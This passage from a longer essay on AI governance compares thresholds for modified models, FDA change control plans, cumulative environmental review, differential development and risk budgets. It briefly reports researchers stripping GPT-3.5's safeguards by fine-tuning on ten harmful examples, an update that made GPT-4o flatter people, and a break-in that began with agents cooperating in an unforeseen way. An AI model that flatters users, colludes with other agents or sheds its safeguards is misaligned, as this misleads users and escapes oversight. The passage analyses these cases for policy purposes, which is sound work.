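Reviewers who approve a model also have to decide which later changes require a new review. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for the result as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The original developer can't escape its duties by making small changes, because the guidelines treat its later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

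This rule is easy to apply because a company doesn't need to know anything about risk, but for the same reason it can miss changes that matter. If three companies in turn each add 30% of the original amount, the model has had 90% more training and none of them has crossed the threshold. A small change can also have a large effect. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from GPT-3.5, a model that OpenAI let customers adapt, by training it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The update that made GPT-4o flatter people was probably also small by this measure.

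The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different approach for medical devices that contain AI. At the end of 2022, Congress let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each change and when it will reject one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes on brain scans could retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as the program still found at least 95% of the strokes in a test set.

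The FDA's guidance recommends that manufacturers discuss how each planned change affects the others and what all of them would do together. A plan can also prevent small losses from adding up. If each update could find 1 percentage point fewer strokes than the version before, a program might go from finding 95% of strokes to 85% after ten updates without breaking a rule. A fixed minimum of 95% would prevent this.

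These plans suit a product with one purpose and changes that its maker can foresee. For a stroke detector, every scan has a right answer. The developer of a frontier model can't list what the next version will be able to do, and customers will find uses that nobody tested. A plan might still cover routine changes, such as faster responses or new languages, and leave reviewers more time for the rest.

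### Adding up projects that different people propose

Environmental regulators have more experience with harm from many small projects. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires American federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. Under regulations from 1978, agencies had to add a project's effects to those of other past, present and foreseeable projects, whoever was responsible for them. The regulations covered serious harm that comes from "individually minor but collectively significant actions".

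Agencies also could not avoid a full study by dividing a project into small parts. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the US Forest Service had reviewed a logging road in Idaho separately from the timber sales it was meant to serve. The road looked fairly harmless without the logging. A federal appeals court ruled that the Forest Service had to consider the road and the sales together, because there was no reason to build the road without the sales.

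A rule against splitting would help with the waiting period in Amodei's plan. Regulators could measure each new model's total improvement over the last one that had gone through the full waiting period. The company with six steps of 15% would have to wait once the total became significant. Reviewers could also treat a model and the agents it will run as one project, as the court did with the road and the logging.

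The American rules became much weaker in 2025. The White House office that had written the regulations rescinded all of them, effective in April, and left agencies to write their own procedures. In May the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the approval of an 88-mile railway from Utah's oil fields. The majority held that the agency did not have to consider the extra drilling at one end of the line or the refining at the other, because those were separate projects in time or place. It also held that courts should defer to agencies about how broad a review should be.

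There were good reasons to limit cumulative review. Between 2010 and 2018 a full environmental study took four and a half years on average, and opponents could delay a wind farm as easily as an oil well. Cumulative review has no natural end, and it didn't stop projects by itself, since an agency could study the total harm and go ahead anyway. European law is stricter about protected natural sites. Officials must consider a project's effects together with those of other projects and, with narrow exceptions, may approve it only if they are certain it won't damage the site. This rule works because it names something to protect, such as a marsh, and people can check whether it is still there, but nobody has defined an equivalent for AI.

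### Choosing what to speed up

The overall limits discussed so far all slow or stop development. In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed instead that people influence the order in which technologies arrive, slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. He called this differential technological development.

The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how fast they arrive. Suppose a tool for designing viruses will arrive in five years and a good defence against them in eight, and each year between the two carries a 2% chance of disaster. The total risk is about 6%. If governments delay both by ten years, the tool arrives in year 15 and the defence in year 18, and the risk is still about 6%. If they delay the tool by one year and bring the defence forward by two, both arrive in year six and the risk from the gap disappears.

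Amodei's essays follow this pattern, although he doesn't use Bostrom's term. In June, he wrote that he worried more that regulators would slow the use of AI in fields such as medicine than that they would miss serious risks there. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he expects AI to produce many more candidates. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting computer predictions in place of some animal tests or trial patients. This would speed up prior approval without abolishing it, and some of the drugs might help against an epidemic.

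A general halt on AI and a general policy of going faster both miss the chance to develop protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. But the two are hard to tell apart. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models do what people want, and it also helped turn ChatGPT into a product with hundreds of millions of users. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first, whether they want to fix the flaws or exploit them. Reviewers would have to judge each line of research on its merits, so differential development needs case-by-case evaluation as much as it needs an overall aim. Companies would also have a reason to describe their own work as defensive.

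### Dividing a 1% risk

The most direct way to join case-by-case review to an overall limit is a risk budget. People first decide how much total risk they will accept, then give each change a share. If the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe over 20 releases, and the risks are equal and independent, each release may carry a risk of about 0.05%. Reviewers could then approve releases one at a time and still keep the total risk within the limit.

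The period matters as well as the number of releases. If laboratories make 20 releases in five years, a 1% budget allows 0.05% for each release, or about 0.2% a year. If they start making 20 releases in one year, the same 0.05% for each release allows 1% a year. A budget for each decade would avoid this, but each release's share would shrink as releases became more frequent.

Nobody can measure a 0.05% risk directly. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a release carries no more risk than that, reviewers would need about 6,000 similar releases without a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers face the same problem, so they estimate the chance of a meltdown from how often parts such as pumps and backup generators fail, and they have decades of records on pumps. AI developers have no comparable list of parts that can fail, and the break-in at Hugging Face began with agents cooperating in a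 way that no one had listed as a failure.

People would therefore estimate the risk of each release from their own beliefs, so they could agree on the budget and still disagree about which releases it allows. Someone who thinks the next frontier model carries a 1% risk will say that it uses up the whole budget, which makes the budget a general halt. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million could approve about 10,000 releases before reaching the limit.

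Rival companies would have to share the budget too. With five companies making 20 releases each, the share for each release falls to about 0.01%. Equal shares for each company would favour newcomers over the leader, while handing out the budget first come, first served would start a race to claim it. The United States solved a similar problem with acid rain in 1990, when Congress capped total sulphur dioxide from power stations, gave out permits largely according to past fuel use, and let companies trade them. That worked partly because instruments in the chimneys measured the gas. An AI company would report its own estimate of the risk, which nobody else could easily check, and a low estimate would let it release more models.

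No government could impose the budget on every country, either. If American companies kept within 1% and Chinese companies used another 1%, the world would face about 2%. The two governments would have to agree on the total and each country's share, and they would have no common way to measure what each had used.

Governments could instead budget something they can count, as Westover's cap on computing for AI research does. The cap would be perhaps 10% of what companies spent at the end of 2026. A company that was spending $20 billion a year could spend $2 billion, and an auditor could check most of that from its bills. But nobody knows how much risk $2 billion of computing would create, and the same amount would create more risk each year as methods improved.
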